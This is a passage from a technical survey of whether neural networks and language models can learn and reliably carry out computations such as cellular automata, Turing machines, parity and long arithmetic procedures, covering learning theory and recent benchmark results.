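| Parametric ReLU (trainable slope for negative inputs) | 23 | 128 of 128 |
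| Quadratic with trainable coefficients | 29 or 34 | 128 of 128 |

The versions with 23 and 29 adjustable numbers leave five of the ordinary weights at their random starting values and train the activation functions instead. Plain ReLU had no successes in 16 runs, which is consistent with its success rate of 3 in 64 in the earlier experiment. At that rate, all 16 runs would fail nearly half the time.

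The shape of the function can't be the whole explanation, because parametric ReLU starts out as a function that only rises, and in many successful runs it stayed that way. Another likely factor is that plain ReLU is flat for negative inputs. If a unit outputs 0 on nearly every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the error on those examples, so gradient descent can't use them to improve the weights. Even a slight slope for negative inputs makes the error depend on the weights again.

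Ahmed and Davis tested only one-step prediction, and their method was sensitive to the training data. The quadratic network succeeded in three quarters of runs when 90 per cent of cells were live at the start, but every network failed at 95 per cent. Even so, their results show that a network can learn Life reliably without being much larger than it needs to be to represent it.

Networks can also fail to learn simple arithmetic that they can represent. Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Logic*, chose weights by hand for a one-layer transformer that adds and subtracts numbers without error, as in 12 + 3 − 5. They then trained 600 networks of the same kind in 12 different ways, and none learned the solution. One of the 12 ways fixed the attention weights in advance so that each number was already paired with its sign, but training still didn't produce the rest of the solution.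 A redesigned network that keeps the numbers apart from the symbols controlling them was more accurate, though still not exact. After training on numbers up to 100, its median error on numbers from 2,000 to 5,000 was about 40, compared with several thousand for the ordinary design.

### Several steps in one pass

A transformer should need more layers to predict further ahead in a single pass, without writing down the steps in between. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, tested this on one-dimensional automata in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of two neighbours on either side. There are about 4.3 billion such rules, and the model was tested on ones absent from its training. It received ten successive rows of 20 cells and predicted what came next.

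The model correctly predicted 96 per cent of cells in the next row, 80 per cent when it had to skip one row, and less than 75 per cent when it had to skip two or three. Giving it the rule helped only with the first two rows. When Burtsev trained models to predict four rows at once, two layers were enough for the first row, but the second took four, the third seven and the fourth ten.

Recursive models get round this by reusing the same layers, as looped transformers do. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, trained several of them to read a Life board and a number k and to output the board k steps later. A 25-weight network can apply Life's rule perfectly, but the best of these models gave a fully correct board 66 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a model without recursion. The best model's average was almost the same on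 tests with new starting patterns or up to ten steps beyond the training range. This suggests that it learned something general about Life, though small boards often settle into stationary or blinking patterns, which would make the extra steps easy.

### How errors compound

The alternative is a rollout, in which the model predicts one step, takes its own prediction as the next input and repeats. LifeGPT, a transformer that Jaime Berkovich and Markus Buehler published in 2025, predicts Life this way. AutomataGPT, a 2026 follow-up, handles many two-dimensional rules and can also infer a rule from examples of its behaviour.

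A rollout stays correct only if the model gets every cell right at every step. Suppose a model makes an error on 0.01 per cent of cells. A 32 × 32 board has 1,024 cells, so if errors are independent, the chance that the whole board is right after one step is

0.9999^1,024 ≈ 0.90.

Ten steps involve 10,240 cells, and the chance that all of them are right is

0.9999^10,240 ≈ 0.36.

After a hundred steps, the chance that the model has made no errors is about 1 in 28,000. Running a computer inside Life would require far greater accuracy. A single step of Rendell's Turing machine from 2000 takes about 30 billion cell updates. To have a 90 per cent chance of simulating that step without error, a model could make no more than about one error in 300 billion updates.

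Real errors are rarely independent, however. A network might handle 511 of the 512 possible neighbourhoods correctly and always get the last one wrong. On random boards with half their cells live, it will get about 99.8 per cent of cells right, but only about one board in seven will be free of errors. On a board where that neighbourhood never occurs, the same network could run for thousands of generations without a mistake. A network that handles all 512 correctly will never make a mistake, provided it rounds each output to 0 or 1 before the next step.

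A model with high per-cell accuracy may apply the correct rule most of the time, or it may consistently apply a slightly wrong rule. Only long rollouts or a check of every neighbourhood can distinguish these cases.

### Rules the model has not seen

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tests whether models can infer a new rule from boards that follow it. In its automata, as in Life, a cell's next state depends on its own state and its number of live neighbours. That gives 18 possible situations, each leading to a live or dead cell, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 possible rules. The models trained on half of these rules. In the main test, a model saw eight successive 8 × 8 boards under a rule from the other half and had to produce the next eight. This eight-board rollout counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right.

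Guo and Liu made sure that the boards they gave the model already contained every situation it would need. The model could predict a cell by finding an earlier cell in the same situation and copying what happened to it.

| Model | Correct rollouts, Life only | Correct rollouts, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 18.9% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 100% | 25.8% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 100% | 85.6% |
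| Transformer, 8 layers | 100% | 52.7% |
| Transformer, 2 layers, with added neighbourhoods | 100% | 99.9% |

The convolutional network predicted 96.3 per cent of cells correctly on the unseen rules but got fewer than one rollout in five entirely right. LifeGPT's design, which Guo and Liu retrained on their own data, got 99.8 per cent of cells and 64 per cent of rollouts right, with large differences between training runs. If the errors had been independent, both models would have got fewer rollouts right, and the convolutional network practically none. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in some rollouts, as one would expect if a model infers some rules fully and others only in part.

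A situation appears on one board and its outcome on the next, and the networks did not reliably learn to connect the two. They had enough information, since both the convolutional network and the transformers could draw on every board they had seen. Five times as much training did not help the convolutional network. In the last row of the table, each cell's token also carried that cell's neighbourhood from the previous board, which added only 704 weights. Another small transformer that paired situations with outcomes automatically was right in every rollout with 2,625 weights, compared with 6.6 million in the ordinary eight-layer model.

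Even when Life was the only rule, changing how the network encoded position made a large difference. Many language models encode a token's position as its place in a single sequence. With this encoding, a two-layer transformer completed only 39 per cent of Life rollouts, and 95 per cent of its errors were at the edges, where the board wraps round. When it encoded the row and column separately, it completed 100 per cent of rollouts.

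How a program uses a trained network can matter as much as the weights. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually refines it into an answer. One such model completed 42 per cent of Life rollouts when it refined all eight future boards together, and 99.9 per cent when it used the same weights but finished each board before starting the next.

In all of these tests, the boards the model sees contain the answer somewhere. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) removed one of the eight entries in the table for Rule 150 from the training signal. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 when an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1. Whenever the neighbourhood for the removed entry occurred, the training program ignored the model's prediction for that cell.

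Guessing the hidden case from similar ones gives the wrong answer, because changing any one of the three cells always changes the result. The only clue comes from predicting several steps in a row, since a wrong value for the hidden case then causes errors in later rows, which training does penalize. In 8 of 80 short runs, a two-layer transformer worked out the missing entry from this clue. With longer training on the entries that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In a related test with a larger rule table, Gray got no successes with a model trained on single steps. Training can therefore recover an exact rule from incomplete evidence, but whether a given run does so depends on the random starting weights and the training method.

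### Is a network that has learned Rule 110 universal?

A network that applies Life's rule without error can in principle run Rendell's Turing machine. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) concludes that a network design called SEAD "itself possesses Turing completeness", on the grounds that a network with this design exactly simulates Rule 110, which is Turing complete. Wei trained a small convolutional network on random rows of 32 cells to predict the next row, and it got every cell right when tested on rows of up to 1,000 cells.

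The claim about accuracy is reasonable. Rule 110 has only eight cases, and a random row of 32 cells usually contains all of them, so a row of 1,000 cells adds no new cases. If the network gets all eight right regardless of what the more distant cells contain, and rounds its output at each step, it will follow Rule 110 for any number of steps.

The claim about universality is true of the design, but it doesn't depend on the training. The formula for Life also works for Rule 110, with different weights. Let

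t = left + 2 × centre + 2 × right.

A cell becomes 1 exactly when t is 2, 3 or 4, so a designer can write down suitable weights without training. Wei's experiment shows that gradient descent can also find working weights when trained on the correct next state of every cell. Wei notes that this is easier than discovering an unknown rule.

The trained network replaces only Rule 110's eight-row table. To use the rule's universality to run a program, someone would still have to prepare Cook's gliders and the infinite repeating patterns on either side, and then watch for his halting sequence. Wei's experiment used random rows and ran no program. SEAD's stopping condition wouldn't detect halting, because it ends a computation when the row stops changing, and in Cook's construction the gliders keep moving even after the simulated machine has halted.

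Two other experiments in the same paper are more informative about learning. A network with 99 weights was trained on 16-digit binary addition and then added numbers with a million digits correctly. A similar network did as well at tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, although Wei tried only one example at that length. This striking length generalisation was possible partly because the training data gave the correct result of each small step, so the networks didn't have to discover how carrying works. They learned one local step, and a loop outside the network repeated it until nothing changed. Adding 1 to a million-digit number made up entirely of 1s takes a million and one repetitions.

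### Training an automaton to compute

Wei's network is a neural cellular automaton, in which a small neural network is the update rule for every cell. In most such automata, each cell holds several numbers from a continuous range instead of a single 0 or 1. People who built computers in Life had a fixed rule and designed a starting pattern to suit it. Researchers who use neural cellular automata usually fix how the input and output appear on the grid, then train the rule to turn one into the other.

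Béna, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata*, hope to eventually build a universal computer this way. So far, they have trained a single rule to copy, multiply, transpose and rotate matrices. Each cell also has fixed values, which they call its hardware, that mark where the input and output are and which operation to perform.

Multiplying matrices is the main operation in a neural network, so Béna and colleagues used the automaton to run a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier's weight matrix was too large for the automaton, so an ordinary program split the multiplication into 8 × 8 blocks, passed them to the automaton and added up the results. The original classifier was right 84 per cent of the time, and the version on the automaton about 60 per cent. Each block came out slightly wrong, and the errors accumulated. Errors don't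 accumulate this way in Life's gates, because a glider is either present or absent.

Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, tried to get exact results by training neural cellular automata as logic circuits. They represent each bit as a disc of cells with a radius of four, and read it as 1 if the disc's average value is positive and 0 if it is negative, so small errors in single cells don't matter. The inputs are on the left of the grid and the outputs on the right, so information has to travel across the cells in between.

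Automata trained to add two 8-bit numbers were almost perfect. Zhechev and Walas tested all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and one model made seven mistakes and another made six. Nobody had programmed a rule for carrying, but a wave moved up the column at about 3.5 steps per bit. Models trained on numbers of at most three bits got at least 98 per cent of output bits right when adding 8-bit numbers. If errors were independent, 98 per cent accuracy per bit would make about 83 per cent of the nine-bit answers fully correct.

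Whether training worked depended on how the inputs were arranged on the grid. With the two 8-bit numbers side by side in two columns, all ten runs reached full accuracy on the training program's random tests, after about 5,000 training steps on average. With both numbers in one column, none of ten runs did so within 20,000 steps.

The trained adders also failed to keep their answers intact. Training had checked the output for at most 128 steps of the automaton. When Zhechev and Walas ran four models for longer, three had only between 2 and 69 per cent of their answers still correct by step 256. This is a serious obstacle to joining such adders into a larger machine, because a computer has to preserve one result while it works on the next. Zhechev and Walas also tried to train one automaton to perform eight operations, including addition, subtraction and bit shifts. After 600,000 training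 steps, it produced nearly all the main result bits correctly, but its carry bit was no more accurate than chance for addition, subtraction and one of the shifts.

*Emergent Models* (Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and treats the starting pattern as the thing to train. A fixed encoder adds the input to a starting state called the program. The automaton then runs until it meets a halting condition, and a fixed decoder reads the answer. Bocchese and colleagues prove that, for a suitable automaton, changing only the program is enough to make it compute any computable function. The program then plays the same role as the rule table on the tape of Turing's universal machine.

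The theorem shows that a suitable program exists but not that a search would find it. The experiments in the paper use much simpler automata, with between 20 and 300 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the better versions, can change the update rule as well as the program. One of these automata has four possible states per cell and represents its input and output as the positions of marked cells. Given a marked cell at position 10, it produces one at position 20. Some of the automata give exact answers to simple arithmetic problems beyond the range they trained on. Bocchese and colleagues state that none of the experiments achieves the universality in their theorem.

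## When does a universality result say anything about learning?

As the Game of Life experiments showed, a network may fail to learn a rule it can represent. A universality proof establishes only that a correct setting of the weights exists. Learning also requires enough examples to distinguish that setting from incorrect ones, and a procedure that finds it in a feasible time.

Proving that a system can represent a function doesn't settle how many examples it needs to learn that function. A lookup table can represent every yes-or-no function of 30 bits, but it has about a billion entries, and a thousand examples leave almost all of them undetermined. Universality also doesn't require any learning. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that even a language model with random weights can perform universal computation.

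### How many examples single out a program?

Suppose the correct answers come from some program of L bits, so there are at most 2^L candidates. If a candidate is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it still matches m independent random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate matches them all is therefore less than 2^L × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

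m ≥ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. Theorists call this an Occam bound, after William of Ockham's preference for simple explanations. With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit program that fits this many examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source.

For a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, with ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is (693.1 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. That is a small dataset, but there are 2^1000 candidate programs, or about 10^301. A computer that tested 10^18 of them per second would need more than 10^275 years to test them all. Doubling the program's length roughly doubles the number of examples but squares the number of candidates.

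The program's running time does not appear in the bound. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that a short program could therefore in principle be learned from few examples even if it runs for a very long time. But without a time limit, finding a short program with a small error is uncomputable.

### All programs at once

If there is no limit on the program's length, no fixed number of examples is enough for every program. For any number of examples m, we can label 2m inputs by tossing a coin for each. Some program produces exactly these labels, since it can store them in a table. A learner that sees m examples has no information about the labels of at least half of the inputs and will get about half of those wrong, for an error rate of about a quarter.

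The VC dimension generalises this argument. It is the largest number d of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) explain in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that when d is finite, the number of examples needed is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. For the class of all programs, d is infinite.

A learner that prefers short programs can still succeed on each individual program, although it needs more examples for longer ones. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner of this kind in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one bit at a time. It gives each program of length L a weight of 2^(−L), using a code in which the weights add up to at most 1. It discards programs that the sequence has contradicted and predicts whichever next bit has more total weight among the remaining programs.

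Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the weight of the correct program, so if that program is L bits long, the learner makes at most L mistakes, even on an endless sequence. However, no computer can carry out the method, because some programs never output another bit and no algorithm can identify all of them.

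Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, can run on a computer and applies to problems where a proposed solution is easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each L-bit program about 2^(−L) of the time. If an L-bit program solves the problem in t steps, the search finds a solution in about 2^L × t steps. Because 2^L doesn't depend on the size of the problem, Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. That factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and 10^301 for a 1,000-bit one.

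*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) treats this constant as too large in practice and proposes reducing it through learning. If experience with related tasks produced a code that expressed the right program in 30 bits instead of 1,000, the constant would fall to about a billion. Most of the improvement would come from the learned code, since the search was already universal without it.

### Parity

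Gradient descent can fail even when a function is easy to represent and a few examples are enough to identify it. The standard example is parity, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed, hidden subset of the n input bits are 1. A small circuit can compute any such function. According to *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023), the number of gates needs to grow only with log n if each gate can compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

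100 bits have 2^100 subsets. Any two give different answers on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the wrong subsets. After 107 examples, the chance that any wrong subset is left is less than 2^100/2^107, or 1 in 128.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset quickly. Take three bits, and let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 for the bits in the subset and 0 for the others. Suppose the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, they give

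s1 + s2 = 1,  s2 + s3 = 1,  s1 + s2 + s3 = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s3 = 1. Then s2 = 0 and s1 = 1, so the subset contains the first and third bits. For 100 bits, the same method takes on the order of a million operations.

Gradient descent gets almost no information about which subset is correct. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that, at any given setting of the weights, the gradient is almost the same for nearly all parity functions. A deeper or wider network doesn't help. The hidden subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between the correct answers and how the network's output changes as a weight changes. The 2^100 parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, so one pattern of change can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. For a typical subset, the correlation is about 2^(−50), or 10^(−15), far smaller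 than the random variation between batches of training examples.

This difficulty is smaller if the learner knows that the subset has only three bits, because there are then just 161,700 possibilities and the correlations can be much larger. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) also shows that gradient descent can learn any parity function in polynomial time if it uses small batches and starts from carefully constructed weights, which don't depend on the hidden subset. However, Goel, Kakade and colleagues object in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) that someone has already built the learning algorithm into this kind of network.

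### Searching for a learning algorithm

Goel and colleagues designed a network that can find such an algorithm itself. Its first layer stores the training examples, one per row of a grid. A small network then repeatedly updates every cell from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same weights for every cell and every round, much like the rule of a cellular automaton. With suitable weights, each round of updates carries out one step of a Turing machine. That machine can run a learning algorithm that reads the stored examples and classifies a new input.

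The number of shared weights depends on how many states the machine has, not on the amount of data. So if the training program picks these weights at random from a suitable finite set, its chance of picking the right ones does not depend on the size of the dataset. It tries many random choices and keeps the one that does best on separate test examples. Gradient descent only stores the examples and never changes the shared weights.

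Goel and colleagues prove that this procedure learns about as well as any efficient learning algorithm with a short description. It matches Gaussian elimination on parity. Universality contributes to the result because an architecture that can run every algorithm must have a setting that runs a good learning algorithm.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm's description stays the same size as the problem grows. Otherwise, the number of random choices would not count as a constant. For a machine of size s, the proof guarantees a success probability of at least s^(−c × s²) per choice, where c is a constant. If c were 1, a machine of size 10 could require 10^100 tries. Goel and colleagues call their constants "too large to be directly meaningful" in practice, and they compare the method to running every short program in turn. As with Levin search, treating the program's length as fixed hides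 most of the computation required.

The procedure also isn't guaranteed to match the best possible network. No efficient learner can do that if one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography relies on them.

### Simulations that a limited dataset can identify

Some universality proofs depend on the exact digits of a network's weights, which a finite set of examples may not be enough to determine. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2021) therefore proposes a stricter standard than expressivity. For each target function, the network with the lowest training loss on n random inputs with correct answers must, with probability 0.99, be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs.

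Wei and colleagues proved that transformers meet this standard for Turing machines that run for at most T steps. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of symbols and log T, whereas the known bounds for earlier constructions would grow at least in proportion to T. When T is a million, log₂ T is about 20.

The proof uses a loss that is low only if the network's answers stay the same when its weights change slightly. To show why a simulation might not be that robust, Wei and colleagues consider a network that multiplies the number 1 by a weight of 1 in every layer and answers yes if the result is above 0.5. With 100 layers, lowering each weight by 3 per cent reduces the result to 0.97^100, or about 0.05, so the answer changes. If the network rounds anything above 2/3 to 1 after every layer, the answer stays the same unless a weight changes by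 at least a third. The transformer in the proof has similar rounding layers. It also represents the step number in binary, because using fractions as small as 1/T would make it too sensitive to changes in its weights.

The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss. Wei and colleagues leave open how to find that network and describe their loss as computationally intractable to optimise. They show that a reasonable number of examples is enough, but not that a feasible procedure can learn from them.

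### Supplying the intermediate steps

The examples in that theorem contain only inputs and final answers. Malach obtained efficient learning by adding the steps in between. His simplest models are linear next-token predictors, which choose each token by comparing weighted sums of the text so far. Such a predictor can't directly output whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. It can do so if it first writes a token c:

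- c is 1 if a + b is at least 2, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

For a = b = 1, the predictor writes c = 1, and the answer is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If only one bit is 1, c is 0 and the answer is 1.

Similarly, a predictor can reproduce any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a given length by writing the output of each gate in a circuit as a token. If the training texts contain all these tokens, learning each gate is a separate linear problem whose inputs and correct outputs appear in the text. Malach concludes that linear predictors can learn any efficiently computable function.

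This result depends mostly on the complete traces. For parity, a linear predictor needs only about log n intermediate tokens, but whoever writes them must already know the hidden subset or have access to a system that encodes it. Malach acknowledges that long traces may be costly or impossible to obtain. He introduces length complexity, the number of intermediate tokens a type of predictor needs for a task. More complex predictors can need fewer tokens but can also be harder to train.

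Malach also trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention to multiply two four-digit numbers, using training texts that spelled out the whole procedure. It got 96.9 per cent of new products exactly right. The test numbers had no more digits than those in training, so the result isn't evidence of length generalisation.

In Malach's theory, each position in the trace has its own weights, so a longer computation needs more weights and more examples. The models therefore form a scaling family in Cui and colleagues' sense.

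### One rule for every step

Joshi and colleagues removed this dependence by using the same predictor at every step. In their main example, the tokens record a Turing machine's steps, as in the transformer constructions. A fixed procedure recovers the tape from these tokens, so only the rule table must be learned. A learner can copy the table from the traces, one entry at a time. For example, a single trace of the bit inverter on the input 101 shows all three of its rules.

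A machine with S states has (6S)^(3S) possible rule tables in this model. For ten states, that is 60^30, or about 10^53. With ε = δ = 0.01, the Occam bound gives about 12,700 traces, regardless of how many steps each computation takes. The same number of final answers would be enough in principle, but the learner would have to search for a table that produces them. The efficient method relies on traces that show every state, symbol and move, and on a model with tape reading already built in.

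For other kinds of predictor, Joshi and colleagues' bound on the number of examples needed to learn from traces still grew with the logarithm of T, the number of steps. Hanneke and colleagues showed that the bound need not grow with T for any class of binary predictors with a finite VC dimension. They also proved that if the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate up to linear.

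In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) then found a simple method that needs as few traces as possible, up to a constant factor, when tokens are binary. It trains several predictors on random resamples of the traces and lets them vote on each token. A single predictor that fits the training data has many chances to go wrong in a long computation, but at any given step most of the predictors are usually right, even if different ones fail at different steps. For a million steps and δ = 0.01, 28 predictors are enough. The method still assumes an efficient way to find a predictor that reproduces every training trace.

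Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, reduced the predictor to one neuron. The neuron reads its own earlier outputs, and the weight on each output depends on how long ago it appeared. If the neuron computed three gates at times 1, 2 and 3, the connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third would have to share a weight, since both span one step. At times 1, 2, 5 and 7, all six differences between times are distinct, so every connection can have its own weight. With times chosen this way, a neuron with enough weights can simulate any circuit, and so any polynomial-time Turing machine on inputs of a given length.

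An algorithm can learn this neuron efficiently from complete traces by solving a set of linear inequalities. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such neurons from final answers alone. The neurons can compute the same functions in both cases, so the difference must come from the training data.

Magen and colleagues trained a conventional network to classify small photographs, then recorded traces of its internal values on 4,000 images. A single neuron trained on these traces gave the same answer as the network on about 99.5 per cent of test images. The neuron had learned to copy a computation that the network had already learned from 45,000 labelled images.

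All these guarantees assume that the traces follow one method. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two sources that always reach the same correct answers by different steps. If each source contributes traces for different kinds of question, learning can be as hard as breaking certain cryptographic systems, even when every trace is labelled with its source. The learner can imitate each source on its own questions, but it may have no efficient way to tell which one to imitate on a new question. Efficient learning becomes possible again if the learner can choose which source to ask for each trace during training.

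## How accurately do trained language models carry out long computations?

A language model given a rule table can usually apply the right rule many times in a row, but even a small error rate is enough to spoil a long computation. In the most direct test so far, the best model had made a mistake by step 60 in more than three quarters of the runs that lasted that long. Other systems have completed over a million steps without an error by splitting up the work and voting on each step.

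### Running random Turing machines

Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, used four language models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) as universal machines. They gave each model a Turing machine's rule table and starting tape, and asked it to write out the tape after one transition (one step of the machine).

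The instructions broke each transition into seven small operations, such as finding the current state and looking up the matching rule, and required the model to explain each one. The bit inverter's first transition on 101 turns q101 into 0q01, with the state q written just before the scanned symbol. Software compared the model's tape with the correct one. If the tapes matched, the software prompted the model for the next transition; otherwise it ended the run.

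Lima and colleagues generated 116 random machines with two, four or eight states and starting tapes of 8 to 64 symbols. Each machine halts after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions. Every model ran every machine twice, once with the whole conversation so far in its context window and once with only the instructions, the rule table and the current tape, for a total of 928 runs.

Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 transitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full conversation did best, but from the 60th transition onward its accuracy was below 25 per cent. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, both with the full conversation, completed any of the 128-transition runs.

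Accuracy at a given transition here means the share of runs still free of error at that point, counting only machines that run that long. The paper's introduction wrongly describes the 25 per cent as the chance of predicting a correct transition. If a quarter of runs complete 60 transitions without error and errors are independent, the accuracy per transition is the 60th root of 0.25, or about 97.7 per cent, which is roughly one mistake in 44 transitions.

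Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, made no mistakes when Schuurmans and colleagues had it look up rules for two symbols at a time. In this experiment, the model had to copy the entire tape at every transition, and accuracy fell somewhat as the starting tapes got longer.

Lima and colleagues fixed the sampling temperature and random seed but left other settings at their defaults, which affect how much a model reasons before it answers. In the runs without the earlier conversation, every request was about the same size, so the token totals allow a rough comparison of how much each model wrote. Gemini wrote about four times as much per transition as GPT-5.2 and five times as much as GPT-5.4. DeepSeek wrote the most but did worse than Gemini, so writing more was not enough to ensure better results. All four models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the Gemini version dates from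 June 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Tag systems

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with tag systems. Their benchmark, TMBench, consists of 100 random systems that use five symbols and delete two at each step. If the rules include B → D, C → EEEDD and E → D, for example, one string develops as

BAEEC → EECD → CDD → DEEEDD.

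Each model had to list the string after each of up to 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every step right for 94 of the 100 systems, which corresponds to about 99.8 per cent accuracy per step. Grok 3 did so for 86 systems and GPT-4.1 for 26.

Wu and colleagues then selected ten systems and had Gemini continue each for up to 1,000 steps. Its first mistake came anywhere from step 16 to step 683, depending on the run. They concluded that a model that generates text one token at a time must eventually fail. Any constant chance of error eventually leads to failure, but this is true of ordinary computers too. In practice, reliability depends on how small that chance is and whether anything catches the errors.

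Accuracy depends on the difficulty of each step as well as the number of steps. Gemini's accuracy was stable when the tag systems deleted between two and nine symbols per step, but it declined beyond ten and was close to zero beyond 15. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that models did much worse on finite automata with many possible actions in each state than on those with many states but few actions.

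### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculation of accuracy per step assumes that a model is equally reliable at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt assigns a number to each word in a list. At each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, was almost always right on the first turn. But when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning, it made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

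Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. They counted a new answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. The model made more new errors at turn 100 when the conversation contained more earlier errors. Larger models were affected too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

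This effect can't explain why accuracy fell in Lima and colleagues' experiment, because they ended each run at the first mistake, so the conversation contained only correct transitions. Keeping the conversation helped in that experiment, perhaps because the earlier transitions served as worked examples. *SKILL.state* (2026) describes a system that does better by discarding its reasoning after each step and keeping only a validated record of the current state. A long history can help or hurt, depending partly on whether it is correct.

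Reasoning before answering also lets a model do far more in one response. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, each standing for a number, and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without any intermediate text, even DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six. Gemini came last of the four but first on Turing machines and tag systems, so a model's rank on one kind of computation doesn't predict its rank on another. Addition is less sequential than running a Turing machine, since a model can add the numbers in any order.

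In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with instructions such as "divide the fourth value by the second". Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent on the shortest procedures to 20 per cent on the longest. On the longest procedures, the ten models that usually showed their working completed an average of about 27 of the 95 steps before their first mistake.

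Long procedures can produce enormous numbers, but even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from about 60 to 34 per cent as the procedures got longer. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake at every length, but in longer procedures a larger share of first mistakes came from skipping a step or using the wrong earlier value.

The final answers did not always show whether the working was correct. On the longest procedures, 43 per cent of the failures were responses with no readable answer, so some models may have calculated correctly but failed to report the result. Seven of the ten models made a wrong step but still reached the right answer in 12 to 20 per cent of cases.

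### Training on the steps of an algorithm

Training can make execution more reliable, including on inputs longer than those in the training data. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, trained small transformers to write out an algorithm as a series of lines. Each line copies the previous one with a few changes, as a Turing machine's tape changes from step to step. To add 4324 and 139, the model in effect writes:

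| Digits still to add | Calculation | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4324 + 139 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 432 + 13 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 0 | 63 |
| 43 + 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 | 463 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4463 |

Every line contains all the information needed for the next, so the model can work with a window of only 500 tokens and lose the older lines. Because the format relies on accurate copying, Hou and colleagues used a positional encoding that restricts some attention heads to the nearest few tokens. Earlier work had found that this encoding helps models copy long strings.

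One model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits added 100-digit numbers with 98 per cent accuracy. Another model multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers with 97 per cent accuracy. Results on the longer numbers varied considerably with the random starting weights.

Hou and colleagues trained transformers on ten random Turing machines with five states and 15 symbols. The models predicted a single transition almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. The researchers did not test whole runs, and they noted that errors might accumulate over many transitions.

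Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, applied the idea to an existing language model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 18 tasks, they wrote a program that solves the problem and prints every step, then trained the model on the printed text. Each step is small, and the text repeats the values a step needs just before using them, so the model doesn't have to find them far back in the text and calculate with them at the same time.

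| Task | Lengths in training | Longest lengths tested | Accuracy at longest lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding large numbers | 10–30 | 41–50 | 86.5% |
| Comparing numbers | 5–10 | 21–50 | 90.0% |
| Population growth | 1–10 | 26–50 | 84.4% |
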